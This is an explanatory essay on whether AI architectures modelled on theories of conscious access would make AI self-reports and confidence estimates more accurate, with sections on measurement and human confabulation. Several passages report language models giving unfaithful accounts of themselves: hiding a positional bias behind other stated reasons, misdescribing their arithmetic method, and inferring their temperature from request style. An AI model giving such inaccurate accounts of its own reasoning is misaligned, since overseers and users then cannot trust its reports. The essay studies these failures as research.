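# Would architectures modelled on the brain's conscious access make AI systems' reports about themselves more reliable?

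## The theories of conscious access behind the proposals

Information is consciously accessed when a person can report it, reason with it and use it to guide action. At any moment, only a small part of what the brain processes is accessible in this way. Someone reading this sentence, for example, can say what it is about or argue with it, but is not aware of how their brain turned the marks on the page into words. Since the late 1980s, psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers have developed theories of why some information becomes accessible and the rest does not. Several of these theories describe the mechanism abstractly enough for an engineer to copy it.

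Some AI researchers want to model systems on the brain's conscious access, usually to make them more capable. If human thoughts become reportable because of a particular arrangement of parts in the brain, a machine with a similar arrangement might also report on itself more accurately. That would be useful because people routinely ask AI systems how sure they are of an answer or how they reached it, and a reply is only worth having if it depends on what actually happened inside the system. To judge this idea, we need to know what those parts are, and the theories differ about them.

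### Access and felt experience

The ambiguity of the word "conscious" causes trouble here. The philosopher Block (1995) distinguished two of its meanings in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*. Phenomenal consciousness is felt experience, such as what it is like to smell something or to be in pain. Access consciousness concerns what a mind can do with information. By Block's definition, a state is access-conscious if its content is ready for use as a premise in reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech. These three conditions are together sufficient, but Block does not require the one about speech, because he wants to allow that chimpanzees have access-conscious states. He still thinks reportability is often the best practical guide to access consciousness.

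The neurological condition blindsight shows why the word "rational" matters. Patients with damage to the primary visual cortex, the first cortical stage of vision, typically have a blind region in their field of view. When an experimenter flashes a vertical line in that region, a patient with blindsight reports seeing nothing, but guesses correctly when asked whether the line was vertical or horizontal. Some patients, though not all, can reliably guess location, motion and direction in this way, and can shape a hand to fit an object that they say they cannot see.

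So the information is in the brain and influences behaviour, but the patient cannot use it unprompted. In an explanation he calls highly speculative, Block suggests that a specialised visual process still registers the line and can influence a forced choice through a direct connection, but that damage has cut the route to the central system that handles reasoning and report. On this account, the patient can reason about the line only after hearing and believing his own guess, so he learns what his visual system registered much as a bystander would. His answer "nothing" is sincere but wrong as a report of what his visual system picked up, and guessing well does not correct it.

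These patients apparently lack both experience of the line and access to information about it, which is the source of the confusion in Block's title. Block argues that their failure to use the information doesn't show that the function of experience is to make information usable, because the missing access could explain the failure just as well. To separate the two, he imagines a "superblindsighter" who has learned to prompt himself, so that he has access to knowledge of the line without any visual experience of it. Block does not know of an actual case, but the example helps show the distinction. Reporting and reasoning belong to access by definition, so an account of them need not explain experience.

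Not everyone divides consciousness this way. Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues (2025), in *On a confusion about there being two types of consciousness*, argue that consciousness is a single thing that requires both access and phenomenal content. On their view, access alone is unconscious processing, so an AI system could have access to its internal states without being conscious. Workspace theorists such as the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene instead identify consciousness with access. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Does Global Workspace Theory Solve the Question of AI Consciousness?*, doubts that near-future evidence could establish this identity for every possible mind, even if it holds in humans. These disputes are about experience and don't affect the functional notion of access, which is the only notion needed to ask whether reports are accurate.

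### Global workspace theory, from stimulus to report

Global workspace theory is the theory that AI designers have tried to copy most often. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed it in 1988, and it was the first cognitive model of consciousness, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness*. Baars drew partly on artificial intelligence, as *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) recounts. AI researchers had built "blackboard" programs, in which separate routines posted their results where the others could read them. Dehaene, Jean-Pierre Changeux and Lionel Naccache later turned Baars's idea into a theory about neurons, and the current proposals bring it back to AI.

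Dehaene and Naccache (2026) restate the theory in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, a commentary on Anthropic's language model Claude. The theory starts with specialised processors, separate brain circuits that handle functions such as vision, language and movement quickly and in parallel. These circuits can do a great deal without conscious access. Dehaene, Lau and Kouider (2017) collected examples of this in *What is consciousness, and could machines have it?* In one, people process the written word "four" more efficiently when the digit 4 has flashed just before it, even if they never noticed the digit.

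These processors have to compete for the workspace, the hub that connects them, because it can hold very little. A representation enters the workspace because the stimulus is strong or because attention has amplified it for the task at hand. Attention is different from access, however. Dehaene and colleagues describe attention as a series of unconscious sieves, and experimenters have directed people's attention to an object, and so amplified its processing, without the object reaching awareness.

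Conscious access begins abruptly. About a quarter of a second after a stimulus appears, the activity it caused either dies away in specialised circuits or suddenly amplifies itself into a sustained pattern across the prefrontal cortex and many connected regions. Neuroscientists call this amplification ignition. At the threshold of visibility, the same stimulus can cause ignition on one trial and not on the next, and intermediate responses are rare.

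After ignition, neurons with long-range connections broadcast the winning representation across the cortex, so that any receiving processor can use it. In this account, report needs no separate machinery, because the processors that produce language are among the receivers. A thought can be reported for the same reason that it can be used in planning or stored in memory. The workspace is also a bottleneck, because while one thing occupies it, others must wait or go unnoticed. This is how people absorbed in a task can fail to see a person in a gorilla suit.

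Theorists disagree about how sharp the boundary of the workspace is. Schwitzgebel notes that all-or-none entry is the dominant version, but the philosopher Daniel Dennett preferred to speak of "fame in the brain". Fame comes in degrees, so a content can influence some processes and miss others. Certain visual illusions fit Dennett's picture. People say that one object looks smaller than another of the same size, yet open their fingers to the same width when they reach for either. Defenders of ignition can treat such cases as atypical or attribute them to unconscious exchanges between modules. The disagreement matters for self-reports because all-or-none entry would make everything in the workspace available to speech as well as to other processes, whereas if access comes in degrees, a content may never reach speech, and a system could then act flexibly on information it cannot describe.

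Another long-standing objection is that most experiments find out what a person saw by asking, so the late, widespread brain activity that workspace theorists cite as evidence may partly reflect reporting rather than the experience itself. Mudrik and colleagues note that when experimenters stop asking for reports, the prefrontal activity usually shrinks a good deal, though some of it remains. This is a serious objection to a theory of experience, but it matters much less here because a designer of self-reporting systems would want to copy the mechanisms that produce reports.

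### Four conditions for a workspace

An engineer needs something more definite than a story about neurons. Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, supplied it. Nineteen researchers from philosophy, neuroscience and machine learning went through the main scientific theories and drew from them fourteen properties to look for in an AI system. Global workspace theory accounts for four, each building on the one before:

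1. **Modules.** The system has several specialised subsystems that can work in parallel. They need not be sealed off from one another, and their specialities may emerge in training.
2. **A bottleneck.** The workspace has less capacity than the modules that feed it have together, and an attention mechanism selects what gets in.
3. **Global broadcast.** Whatever is in the workspace is available to all the modules, including the ones that process input. Information therefore has to flow back from the hub to the parts that fed it, which a purely one-way network cannot do.
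4. **State-dependent attention.** What the workspace takes up next depends on the present state of the system as well as on new input, so that it can query one module after another in the course of a complex task.

Butlin and colleagues illustrate the last condition with the example of planning a dinner party. The workspace holds the goal while different modules in turn supply information about what is in the fridge, how a dish would taste and how the guests would get on.

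The four conditions do not include ignition, so a machine could meet them all and still lack the step that neuroscientists treat as a signature of access. The attention mechanism in today's language models, for instance, weights its inputs by degrees and has nothing like an all-or-none switch. A very small system might also meet the conditions. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* cites a suggestion from 2020 that two peripheral neurons, connected to a small recurrent workspace, already satisfy the theory's functional criteria. Nobody would expect an informative self-report from a network of that size. Having a workspace does not guarantee accurate self-reports, and any link between the two has to be established by measurement.

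Butlin and colleagues made their list for a different purpose, to judge how likely a given system is to have experiences. That use depends on computational functionalism, the disputed thesis that performing the right computations is necessary and sufficient for consciousness. Treating the list as a list of parts requires no such thesis.

### Global availability and self-monitoring

Broadcasting makes information available to the whole system but doesn't check whether that information is reliable. Dehaene and colleagues built their 2017 review around this gap. They call global availability C1: a piece of information is selected for broadcasting, which makes it available for computation and report. C2 is self-monitoring, in which a system obtains information about its own processing, such as how likely a decision is to be right, whether its last response was an error, whether it remembers a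 name, or whether an image came from the eyes or from imagination. C0 is their label for processing that involves neither, which they say includes much of what the brain does and most of what neural networks did at the time.

Their running example is a car whose fuel light comes on. In an ordinary car the light is a C0 signal. No other part of the car responds to it, so the car drives past filling stations even though they may be on its own GPS map. In a car with C1, the low-fuel signal reaches the other modules, which can then work on the problem together. If the car has C2 as well, it also keeps a record of its own capacities, which lists its subprograms and estimates how likely each is to succeed at a given job. The car updates this list when a part begins to fail.

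In people, monitoring and availability can each occur without the other. Typists slow down after hitting a wrong key even when they do not consciously notice the slip. Some process has detected the error and adjusted the fingers, but the typist could not report it, so this is monitoring without availability. False memories involve availability without accurate monitoring, because the person can recall the memory and describe it at length but has no accurate sense of how far to trust it.

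The workspace itself partly explains that second case. According to Dehaene and colleagues, unconscious processes work with probabilities, judging for example that a shape is probably a dog but possibly a fox. Only a single sample, a dog, enters the workspace. The information about uncertainty is often lost on the way, and people end up overconfident in what they perceive. An AI system given a workspace and nothing else might have the same fault. It could report its conclusion but have no accurate record of how uncertain that conclusion was.

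A monitor on its own has a different weakness, which is that its signal may correct behaviour, as with the typist, but never reach the part of the system that produces words. To state its confidence, a system needs both an estimate and a way to put that estimate into words, and the workspace is one such way. Dehaene and colleagues expect combining a monitor with a workspace to help, because a confidence signal that enters the workspace can persist over time, be used in explicit reasoning and be shared with other people. They interpret blindsight as a loss of both capacities. Patients cannot report the stimulus, and they cannot judge how well they are doing, since they believe they are guessing.

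In a January 2018 letter to *Science*, Olivia Carter and six other consciousness researchers objected that neither C1 nor C2 is necessary or sufficient for subjective experience. They added that many AI systems already project winning representations globally and produce confidence estimates. Dehaene and colleagues answered that the claim about experience begs the question. The point about existing systems matters more for self-reports. If simple forms of C1 and C2 are already common, it is more useful to ask what changes when someone adds a better version than to ask whether a machine has them.

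### Two theories of the monitor

Workspace theory covers how information becomes reportable in fair detail, but it covers how a system comes to know about itself in much less detail. Two other families of theory address this second question.

Higher-order theories hold that a mental state is conscious only if its owner is in some way aware of being in it. This awareness requires a higher-order representation, meaning a representation of another representation. A visual representation of a red apple is first-order, while a belief that one has that representation is higher-order. The version easiest to translate into engineering is perceptual reality monitoring theory, associated mainly with Hakwan Lau, who co-developed the C1 and C2 scheme. Activity in a perceptual system can come from the outside world or from expectation, imagination, memory or noise. According to the theory, a mechanism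 automatically tells these sources apart, and a perceptual state is conscious when the mechanism classes it as reliable. Stephen Fleming's closely related higher-order state space theory is about reports of the form "I am aware of X". On this theory, a higher-order state signals how probable it is that the perceptual system represents X at all. Higher-order theorists accept that broadcasting happens in the brain but deny that it is enough for consciousness, because they think a representation can be in the workspace, available for reasoning, and remain unconscious.

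Attention schema theory, developed by the neuroscientist Michael Graziano, proposes that the brain controls attention much as it controls the body. To control the body, the brain uses a body schema, a simplified internal model of the body and its position. To control attention, it uses a model that represents what attention is currently on and helps predict where it will go. When this model represents a person as attending to an apple, the person believes they are aware of the apple and says so. According to the theory, awareness seems so immediate and mysterious to people because the model leaves out the details of how attention works. More than its rivals, attention schema theory is meant to explain what people believe and say about their own consciousness, including their mistaken beliefs.

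The theory's ability to explain mistakes should temper engineers' hopes. A reality monitor is useful only to the extent that it is right about which representations to trust, but a crude or partly false attention schema might still be useful for controlling attention. Reports that drew on such a schema would be only as accurate as the schema itself, and the theory doesn't guarantee that it is accurate about what a questioner wants to know.

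### What an engineer would add

For the workspace, Butlin and colleagues describe a design that uses standard machine learning parts. At each step every module $i$ offers some information, a vector $v_i$, together with a key $k_i$ that indicates what is on offer. The workspace computes a query $q$ from its own current state. The similarity between the query and each key, normalised across the modules, determines how much each module contributes. In the usual form of this mechanism,

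$$w_i = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_i)}{\sum_j \exp(q \cdot k_j)}, \qquad \text{input to the workspace} = \sum_i w_i v_i .$$

The weights $w_i$ add up to one, so the modules compete, and one can gain influence only if others lose it. Selection is state-dependent because the query depends on what the workspace already holds. The new contents then go back to every module. The designer can keep the workspace's capacity small by giving it few dimensions, or by building it as a network with attractors, which are stable states that many different starting points settle into. Butlin and colleagues expect training to be the hard part, because the system still has to learn to call on its modules in a useful order. Several groups have built versions of all or part of this design.

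The reality monitor is a second network that reads the activations of one layer of the first and outputs the probability that the representation in that layer is accurate. Dehaene and colleagues mention a similar design, in which a higher network learns to predict how well the first will perform, and can do so even when the first network's workings are opaque. Advocates of reality monitoring theory also require that the monitor's output feed a general system for forming beliefs and choosing actions, and that this system have a strong tendency to follow it.

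An attention schema is a further model that represents the current state of the system's attention, predicts how it will change and helps to steer it. The attention layers in language models direct the flow of information but have no built-in model of how they direct it.

These parts would be relevant to different kinds of statement. A workspace might help a system to make self-reports (statements about its own internal state) about which of several considerations it was working with, and an attention schema might help it to report what it was concentrating on. A reality monitor, or a network that predicts performance, would be most directly relevant to self-assessment, which is the system's estimate of how well it is doing, such as a 70 per cent chance that its answer is right. The theories give reasons to expect some connection in each case, but they describe human access, and whether the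 parts do the same job in a machine has to be tested.

A fair test compares a system that has a workspace, a monitor or a model of its own attention with an otherwise identical version that lacks that component. The component helps if the system's self-reports or self-assessments are more accurate with it than without it.

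## What a reliable self-report is and how it is measured

To test whether a component makes self-reports more accurate, an experimenter has to check the reports, and the way to check them depends on what they are about. "I am thinking of soccer" is a report on the content of a state. "I am 80% sure" is a report on performance, or a self-assessment. "I carried the one" is a report on process, since it describes how the system got from the question to the answer.

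Reports on performance are the easiest to check, because the experimenter needs only the system's answers, its stated confidence and an answer key. Reports on content and process can be checked only if someone knows independently what was happening inside the system, and a plausible report can be wrong. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Turpin and colleagues, who showed language models a series of multiple-choice examples in which the first option was always correct. The models began to favour the first option, but when asked to explain their answers, they generally gave other reasons and did not mention the pattern. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, notes that models can also misdescribe how they calculate, so a model that says "I carried the one" may be describing the method schools teach rather than the one it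 used.

All three kinds of report concern the system's state at a particular moment. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) separates this kind of monitoring from a system's general knowledge of its own abilities and habits. For example, a model may have learned in training that models like it are bad at long multiplication. It can state this truthfully without any information about the particular problem it has been given.

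### Confidence in an answer

Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a system gives a hundred answers with 80% confidence and about eighty are right, it is well calibrated at that level.

Type-2 AUROC measures something else, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Take every possible pair of one right and one wrong answer from the same system, and count the share of pairs in which the right answer had the higher confidence. A tie counts as half. With $n_R$ right answers, $n_W$ wrong ones, and confidences $c_r$ and $c_w$,

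$$\text{AUROC}_2 = \frac{1}{n_R\, n_W} \sum_{r,w} \left( \mathbf{1}[c_r > c_w] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[c_r = c_w] \right).$$

A value of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect separation. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) explains an equivalent way to calculate the AUROC, as the area under a curve called the receiver operating characteristic. Answers with confidence above a chosen cut-off count as high-confidence. The curve plots the share of right answers that are high-confidence against the share of wrong answers that are, as the cut-off moves. "Type-2" means that the judgement is about one's own answer, whereas a type-1 judgement is about the world.

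Selective accuracy is accuracy on the questions a system chooses to answer. It is informative only alongside the share of questions answered, since a system that answers one easy question in a hundred can score 100%.

Two imaginary agents show how much these measures can differ. Each answers ten questions and gets eight right. Agent A gives a confidence of 0.8 every time. Agent B gives 0.99 for each right answer and 0.90 for each wrong one.

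| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Mean confidence | 0.80 | 0.972 |
| Type-2 AUROC | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Accuracy after declining the two least certain answers | 0.80 on average | 1.00 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.160 | 0.162 |

Agent A is calibrated on average, but its confidence can't help anyone find its two mistakes. Pairing each of its 8 right answers with each of its 2 wrong ones gives 16 pairs, and in every pair the two answers have the same confidence. Agent B gives the right answer higher confidence in all 16 pairs. However, its mean confidence is (8 × 0.99 + 2 × 0.90) / 10 = 0.972, about 17 percentage points above its accuracy of 0.80. Both of the answers it gives with 0.90 confidence are wrong, so someone who took that figure at face value would trust a wrong answer.

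The last row of the table is a warning about single scores. The Brier score is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, with a right answer counting as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Fleming and Lau give the standard way of splitting it up:

$$\text{Brier} = \bar{c}(1-\bar{c}) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_j N_j (f_j - \bar{c}_j)^2 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_j N_j (\bar{c}_j - \bar{c})^2 .$$

Here $\bar{c}$ is overall accuracy, and $j$ runs over the confidence levels the system uses. At each level, $f_j$ is the stated confidence, $\bar{c}_j$ the actual accuracy and $N_j$ the number of answers, out of $N$ in total. The first term depends only on overall accuracy and is 0.16 for both agents. The second is the penalty for poor calibration, and the third is the credit for separating right answers from wrong ones. Both are zero for agent A. Agent B has a penalty of 0.162 and a credit of 0.160, which almost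 cancel. The two agents therefore get nearly the same score, although B flagged every error and A flagged none.

Agent B's fault is easier to repair. Anybody with enough marked answers can relabel its two confidence levels and keep the separation between them. Relabelling can't help Agent A, because it only ever uses one level. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, uses a similar pair of models to argue that the usual calibration error gives the better score to the less useful one. Until someone relabels B's levels, though, poor calibration makes its confidence less useful. Phua (2025), in *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, scored small artificial agents with a betting rule. A confidence above 0.5 counts as a bet, which wins a point if the answer is right and loses one if it is wrong. A lower confidence opts out for zero. Agents A and B would both bet on all ten answers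 and score 6. An agent that separated its answers as well as B does, but with its two levels on either side of 0.5, would bet only on the eight right answers and score 8.

Cacioli also tested this in four open-weight language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Ranking the models by how much information their confidence carried about whether their answers were right gave the same order as ranking them by how much accuracy they gained from declining their least confident answers. Ranking them by task accuracy gave a different order. Four models are very few for a claim about rankings, but the mismatch with accuracy was clear on a set of trivia questions. Gemma-2 was the most accurate at 63% but had the lowest type-2 AUROC, 0.76, while the base version of Llama-3 was the least accurate at 48% and had the highest, 0.85.

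Cacioli took each model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the words of its answer, so these figures measure a signal inside the system, not the confidence the model would state if asked. The two can differ a lot. Cacioli cites a finding that more than 78% of stated confidences on a 0–100 scale fall on three round numbers, which makes it hard to distinguish answers by their stated confidence. An experiment on self-reports therefore has to test the confidence a system states.

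### How task accuracy distorts the measures

The crudest distortion in measuring self-knowledge comes from counting only how often a system is correct about whether it knows an answer. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) gives the example of an agent that gets 80% of its answers right and replies "yes" whenever someone asks if it knows the answer. Its self-reports are 80% accurate, though it has no self-knowledge. Scoring right and wrong answers separately shows that it replies "yes" after 100% of its right answers (its hit rate) and 100% of its wrong ones (its false-alarm rate).

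Type-2 AUROC detects that agent, but task accuracy affects it too. Fleming and Lau explain why with an extreme case. Someone guessing between two options will be right half the time, but only by luck, so no amount of self-monitoring could distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones. As the task gets easier, more evidence supports the right answers, so confidence can better separate them from the wrong ones. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, measured the effect in people by comparing harder and easier versions of the same tasks. Type-2 AUROC was higher on the easier versions by an average of 2.29 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*), a very large effect for psychology, although there was no reason to think that anyone's self-monitoring had improved.

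This matters for tests of new architectures because most designers hope their architecture will do the task better. If it does, its AUROC will probably rise too, but the rise may not reflect better self-monitoring.

Psychologists have a correction for tasks with two possible answers. They first measure how well someone tells the two options apart, using $d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$. The rates here refer to the task itself, and $z$ converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. They then calculate meta-$d'$, the $d'$ that an ideal observer would need to produce the same pattern of confidence ratings. The ratio meta-$d'$/$d'$ is the share of the available evidence that reaches the confidence judgement, so 0.7 means that 30% is lost. In Rahnev's data, this ratio still depended on difficulty, but only slightly and in the opposite direction (an effect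 of −0.18).

*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) applied both measures to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether a "the" had been deleted from it. Across the models and tasks, type-2 AUROC closely followed $d'$, with a rank correlation of 0.9. In one comparison, DeepSeek had a higher AUROC for judging sentiment than Mistral had for telling speech from writing, because DeepSeek's task was easier for it, but Mistral had the higher ratio.

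Cacioli argues that this correction does not work for open-ended questions, which have no two options to tell apart, and instead uses the mutual information between confidence and correctness, divided by the total uncertainty about correctness. Rahnev found that scores from 50 trials were too noisy to compare individuals, and recommends at least 100 trials. The scores also depend on accurate marking. When Cacioli checked an automatic marker against human judgements, it had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, mostly because it failed to recognise correct answers inside longer sentences. Fixing this changed which models seemed to have the best self-knowledge.

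### Testing reports on content and process

A statement can be accurate without drawing on the state it describes. In Lindsey's example, a model correctly describes itself as "a transformer-based language model" because it was trained to say so, without inspecting its own architecture. Three tests help to rule out such cases.

One criterion is grounding, which means that a report depends on the internal state it describes. To test this, the experimenter changes that state, leaves everything else alone and sees whether the report changes to match. In concept injection, researchers add the activation pattern of a known concept to a model while it is working and then ask whether it notices anything. They know the right answer because they chose the concept. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) also varies the position of the injection and asks the model where it was,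 since a grounded report should change with the position.

Lindsey adds two conditions. The state's influence on the report has to stay inside the system, because a model that has just written three sentences about the sea can infer from its own text that it is thinking about the sea. The report also has to rest on some internal registration of the state. If an experimenter stimulates the units that push a model towards the word "love" and asks what it is thinking about, the model may begin "I am thinking about" out of habit and then produce "love" because of the stimulation. Lindsey therefore asks whether the model notices an unexpected thought. The stimulation doesn't directly favour the answer "yes", so the model needs a further step to reach it. Lindsey regards this as only indirect evidence of internal registration.

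Grounding alone doesn't establish that a system has any special knowledge of itself. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an experimenter who takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. The person can now report a fever, and the report depends on the fever, but anyone in the room could have read the same thermometer. Song and colleagues therefore require privileged access, which means the system learns about its own state by a process more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

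The usual way to test this is to train two models, the one being studied and an outsider, on the same record of the first model's behaviour. If the first has privileged access, it should predict its own behaviour better than the outsider does. The results so far conflict. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that Binder and colleagues found such an advantage for models predicting their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found none when it trained two 8-billion-parameter models to predict which changes to a prompt would alter their answers. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), an outside model with access to a target's behavioural history predicted the target better than the target did with the same history (a correlation of 0.28 against 0.19). *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's own explanations were better guides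 to its behaviour than explanations from other models that had given the same answer. It is easier for a model to show an advantage in that comparison than in one where the outsider has first studied its record.

The outsider can also be something simpler than a language model. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined experiments in which models had learned to predict labels computed from their own activations. A simple classifier that saw only the input words, not the activations, did as well as the models or better, so the labels could be predicted that accurately from the text alone.

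A report that fails this test may still be accurate, but there is no good reason to ask the system rather than an outside observer, who could supply the same information and would have no stake in the answer.

The remaining test is for false alarms, which are reports of a state that is not there. A system's reports are uninformative if it reports an injected concept on 90% of trials with an injection and on 90% of trials without one. A lower detection rate can be more impressive if false alarms are rare. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives a detection rate of roughly 20% for two Claude models, which had almost no false alarms.

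Untouched trials are a weak control, however, because a model can tell them apart from injected ones by any sign that something is odd. Singh and colleagues added decoy trials, in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept but did not alter its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had done reasonably well without the decoys, often classed the decoys as injections. They still confused the two when the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate answer. Their reports seem to reflect that something is unusual, which is informative but less specific than "I detect an injected thought". Singh and colleagues note that failing on the decoys does not prove that a system lacks a monitor, because it might monitor the content of its states well without being able to identify how that content got there.

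### Why conversation is a poor test

Language models learn from human writing, much of it by people describing their own thoughts. Zakharova's *Missing the Subject* discusses what philosophers call the gaming problem, which is that a system trained on such writing can sound as if it knows its own states whether or not it does. Its words alone therefore can't show whether it has self-knowledge. Asking follow-up questions doesn't solve this, because the questioner never alters the model's internal state or compares its replies with an outsider's guesses, and usually can't tell when the model reports a state it isn't in.

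In Song and colleagues' own experiment, a system fails all three tests while talking quite sensibly. They asked four models from the GPT-4 and Gemini families to write a sentence and then reflect, in a short paragraph, on whether their sampling temperature was high or low. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is. They varied it from 0 to 2, and also varied whether they asked for a factual, neutral or "crazy" sentence.

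The models nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the temperature setting. Their reports followed the style of the request rather than the temperature, so they were poorly grounded, and every "high" at a low setting was a false alarm. The models also showed no privileged access, since they judged their own temperature no better than another model's and did no better than guessing on either. Temperature is hard for a model to report because the software applies it after the network has finished computing, so the network can infer it only from the text. But a reader can't tell from a well-written paragraph about a model's own temperature that the model has no access to it.

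### Controls for comparing architectures

Researchers who add a workspace, a monitor or a self-model to a system usually change several other things too, and any of those other changes might explain better reports.

The new component adds parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A bigger network may do better at both the task and the confidence judgement, so the comparison system should have the same number of parameters, with the extra ones in something ordinary such as a wider layer. Phua used a similar control when testing whether a self-model protects an agent from internal noise. Ordinary compressing layers with the same 64-number output replaced the self-model, to check whether any compression would protect the agent as well.

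A fair comparison also requires the same training signal. Phua's self-model agents were also trained to predict whether the answer they were about to give was right. An agent without this training has had no training incentive to produce useful confidence, so comparing the two would credit the self-model with the effect of the training. Training alone can have a large effect. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Rivera and Africa used light fine-tuning, with no new module, to get models to detect injected patterns with up to 95.5% accuracy.

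The most informative comparison is with a simple confidence output, a single small layer that uses the system's ordinary activations to estimate the chance that the answer is right. It is trained on the same signal as the elaborate module. If it does as well as the module, the module has added nothing to self-assessment. For reports on content, the equivalent is a simple readout trained to name the current content from the same activations.

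Removing a module from a finished system cannot replace this comparison. In Phua's agents, the confidence output receives information only from the self-model, so silencing the self-model is bound to leave that output without information. The lesion shows what the trained agent depends on, but an agent trained from the start with a plain output might have learned to judge itself just as well.

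## Why broadcasting and monitoring should help, and what human errors show

The case for giving a self-reporting machine a workspace and a monitor rests on four premises:

1. The part of a system that produces reports can accurately describe only what it can read.
2. Broadcasting lets that part read more of what drives the system's behaviour.
3. Because the workspace holds very little, the parts that speak and the parts that act have to use the same content, so a report describes what the action was really based on.
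4. A monitor trained on that content can learn to estimate how reliable it is.

If all four premises are true, a system with both components should describe its own states more accurately than the same system without them, and should be better at telling when it is wrong. Humans are a natural test case because, according to workspace theory, the human brain already works this way. Yet people regularly give false accounts of themselves, and their mistakes help show which premises are weak.

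### What a report can draw on

The premise about reading is nearly true by definition. Michel defines introspection as the capacity to select consciously accessible information in order to report it. On this definition, nobody can introspect what is not consciously accessible.

Information theory gives a stricter version. Let $S$ be the internal state that drives a system's behaviour, $W$ the content of its workspace and $R$ its report. The mutual information $I(A;B)$ measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and the entropy $H(W)$ is the average amount of information it takes to specify what the workspace holds. If the reporting process reads only the workspace, then

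$$I(S;R) \;\le\; I(S;W) \;\le\; H(W).$$

The left-hand inequality means that no reporting process can recover a detail that was lost before reaching the workspace. The right-hand one means that a small workspace limits how detailed any report can be. A workspace with only eight possible states carries at most three bits, so reports made from it can't reliably distinguish more than eight internal states, even if the system has millions.

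The inequality allows the reporting process to produce a fluent sentence even when the system's workspace contains nothing relevant, but that sentence will be a guess. People do this too, and psychologists call it confabulation.

### Reasons for choices that people did not make

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked the participant to explain the choice. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had not chosen.

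Participants noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps at the time, or 13%. Including what they said in interviews afterwards, the figure was still no more than 26%. Participants had two seconds, five seconds or unlimited time to choose. More time helped somewhat, but even people who had unlimited time and saw less similar faces noticed no more than 27% of the swaps at the time. Johansson and colleagues called the effect choice blindness.

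The explanations are more relevant here than the detection rates. Three raters, who did not know which explanations followed a swap, scored them for emotion, detail and certainty. They found no difference between explanations of real choices and explanations of choices the participant had not made. Some participants cited a feature that only the substituted face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde woman. Others praised the smile of the face they had originally chosen while holding a photograph of a solemn one, so some trace of the original choice occasionally appeared in what they said.

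In these cases, the photograph in the participant's hand was fully accessible in the workspace, and participants could describe it well, but it wasn't the one they had chosen. Broadcasting gives the reporting process more information. However, if the most available content is irrelevant to the question, broadcasting it may only make a wrong answer more convincing.

People's ordinary explanations look much like their confabulated ones. Johansson and colleagues consider a radical reading of this, on which the ordinary ones are confabulated too. But a true report and a false one can sound alike, so the similarity doesn't show that both are false. It does mean that a listener can't use detail or apparent certainty to tell them apart. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* (2014) lists replications of the basic effect beyond faces, with consumer preferences, moral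 decisions and people's reports of their symptoms.

### How much the participants had noticed

In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) doubt that people are so blind to their choices. They ran the task on a computer with 64 people and swapped the chosen picture in 8 of 30 trials. They also measured participants' pupils, which widen with surprise. Afterwards they told participants about the swaps and asked them to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet.

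In the first experiment, which used colour photographs, participants mentioned 56% of the swaps at the time. They later picked out 83% of the swaps they had not mentioned, and their pupils had widened on those trials as well. Ten people never mentioned a swap during the experiment. All ten said afterwards that they had noticed, and nine had assumed the wrong pictures were part of the experiment.

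The second experiment used black-and-white faces, as Johansson and colleagues had, and the evidence was weaker. Participants mentioned 60% of the swaps but later identified only 29% of the rest. Across both experiments, Grassi and colleagues estimate that people had noticed 65.5% of the swaps they did not mention, but the figure was much lower for faces than for photographs. Participants may have noticed more of the face swaps and then forgotten them, since people remember unfamiliar faces badly. But they might also have worked out or guessed which pairs had changed when they looked through them afterwards, which would make the estimates too high. Participants' pupils widened even for swapped faces that they neither mentioned nor identified later. Grassi and colleagues take this as a sign of noticing, though it could also be a reaction that never became accessible to them.

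They accept that their figures may not apply fully to face-to-face card tricks. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews had confirmed the effect, and that participants had not simply been afraid to say something odd was going on. Some people in these experiments probably miss the swap, while others notice it and keep quiet.

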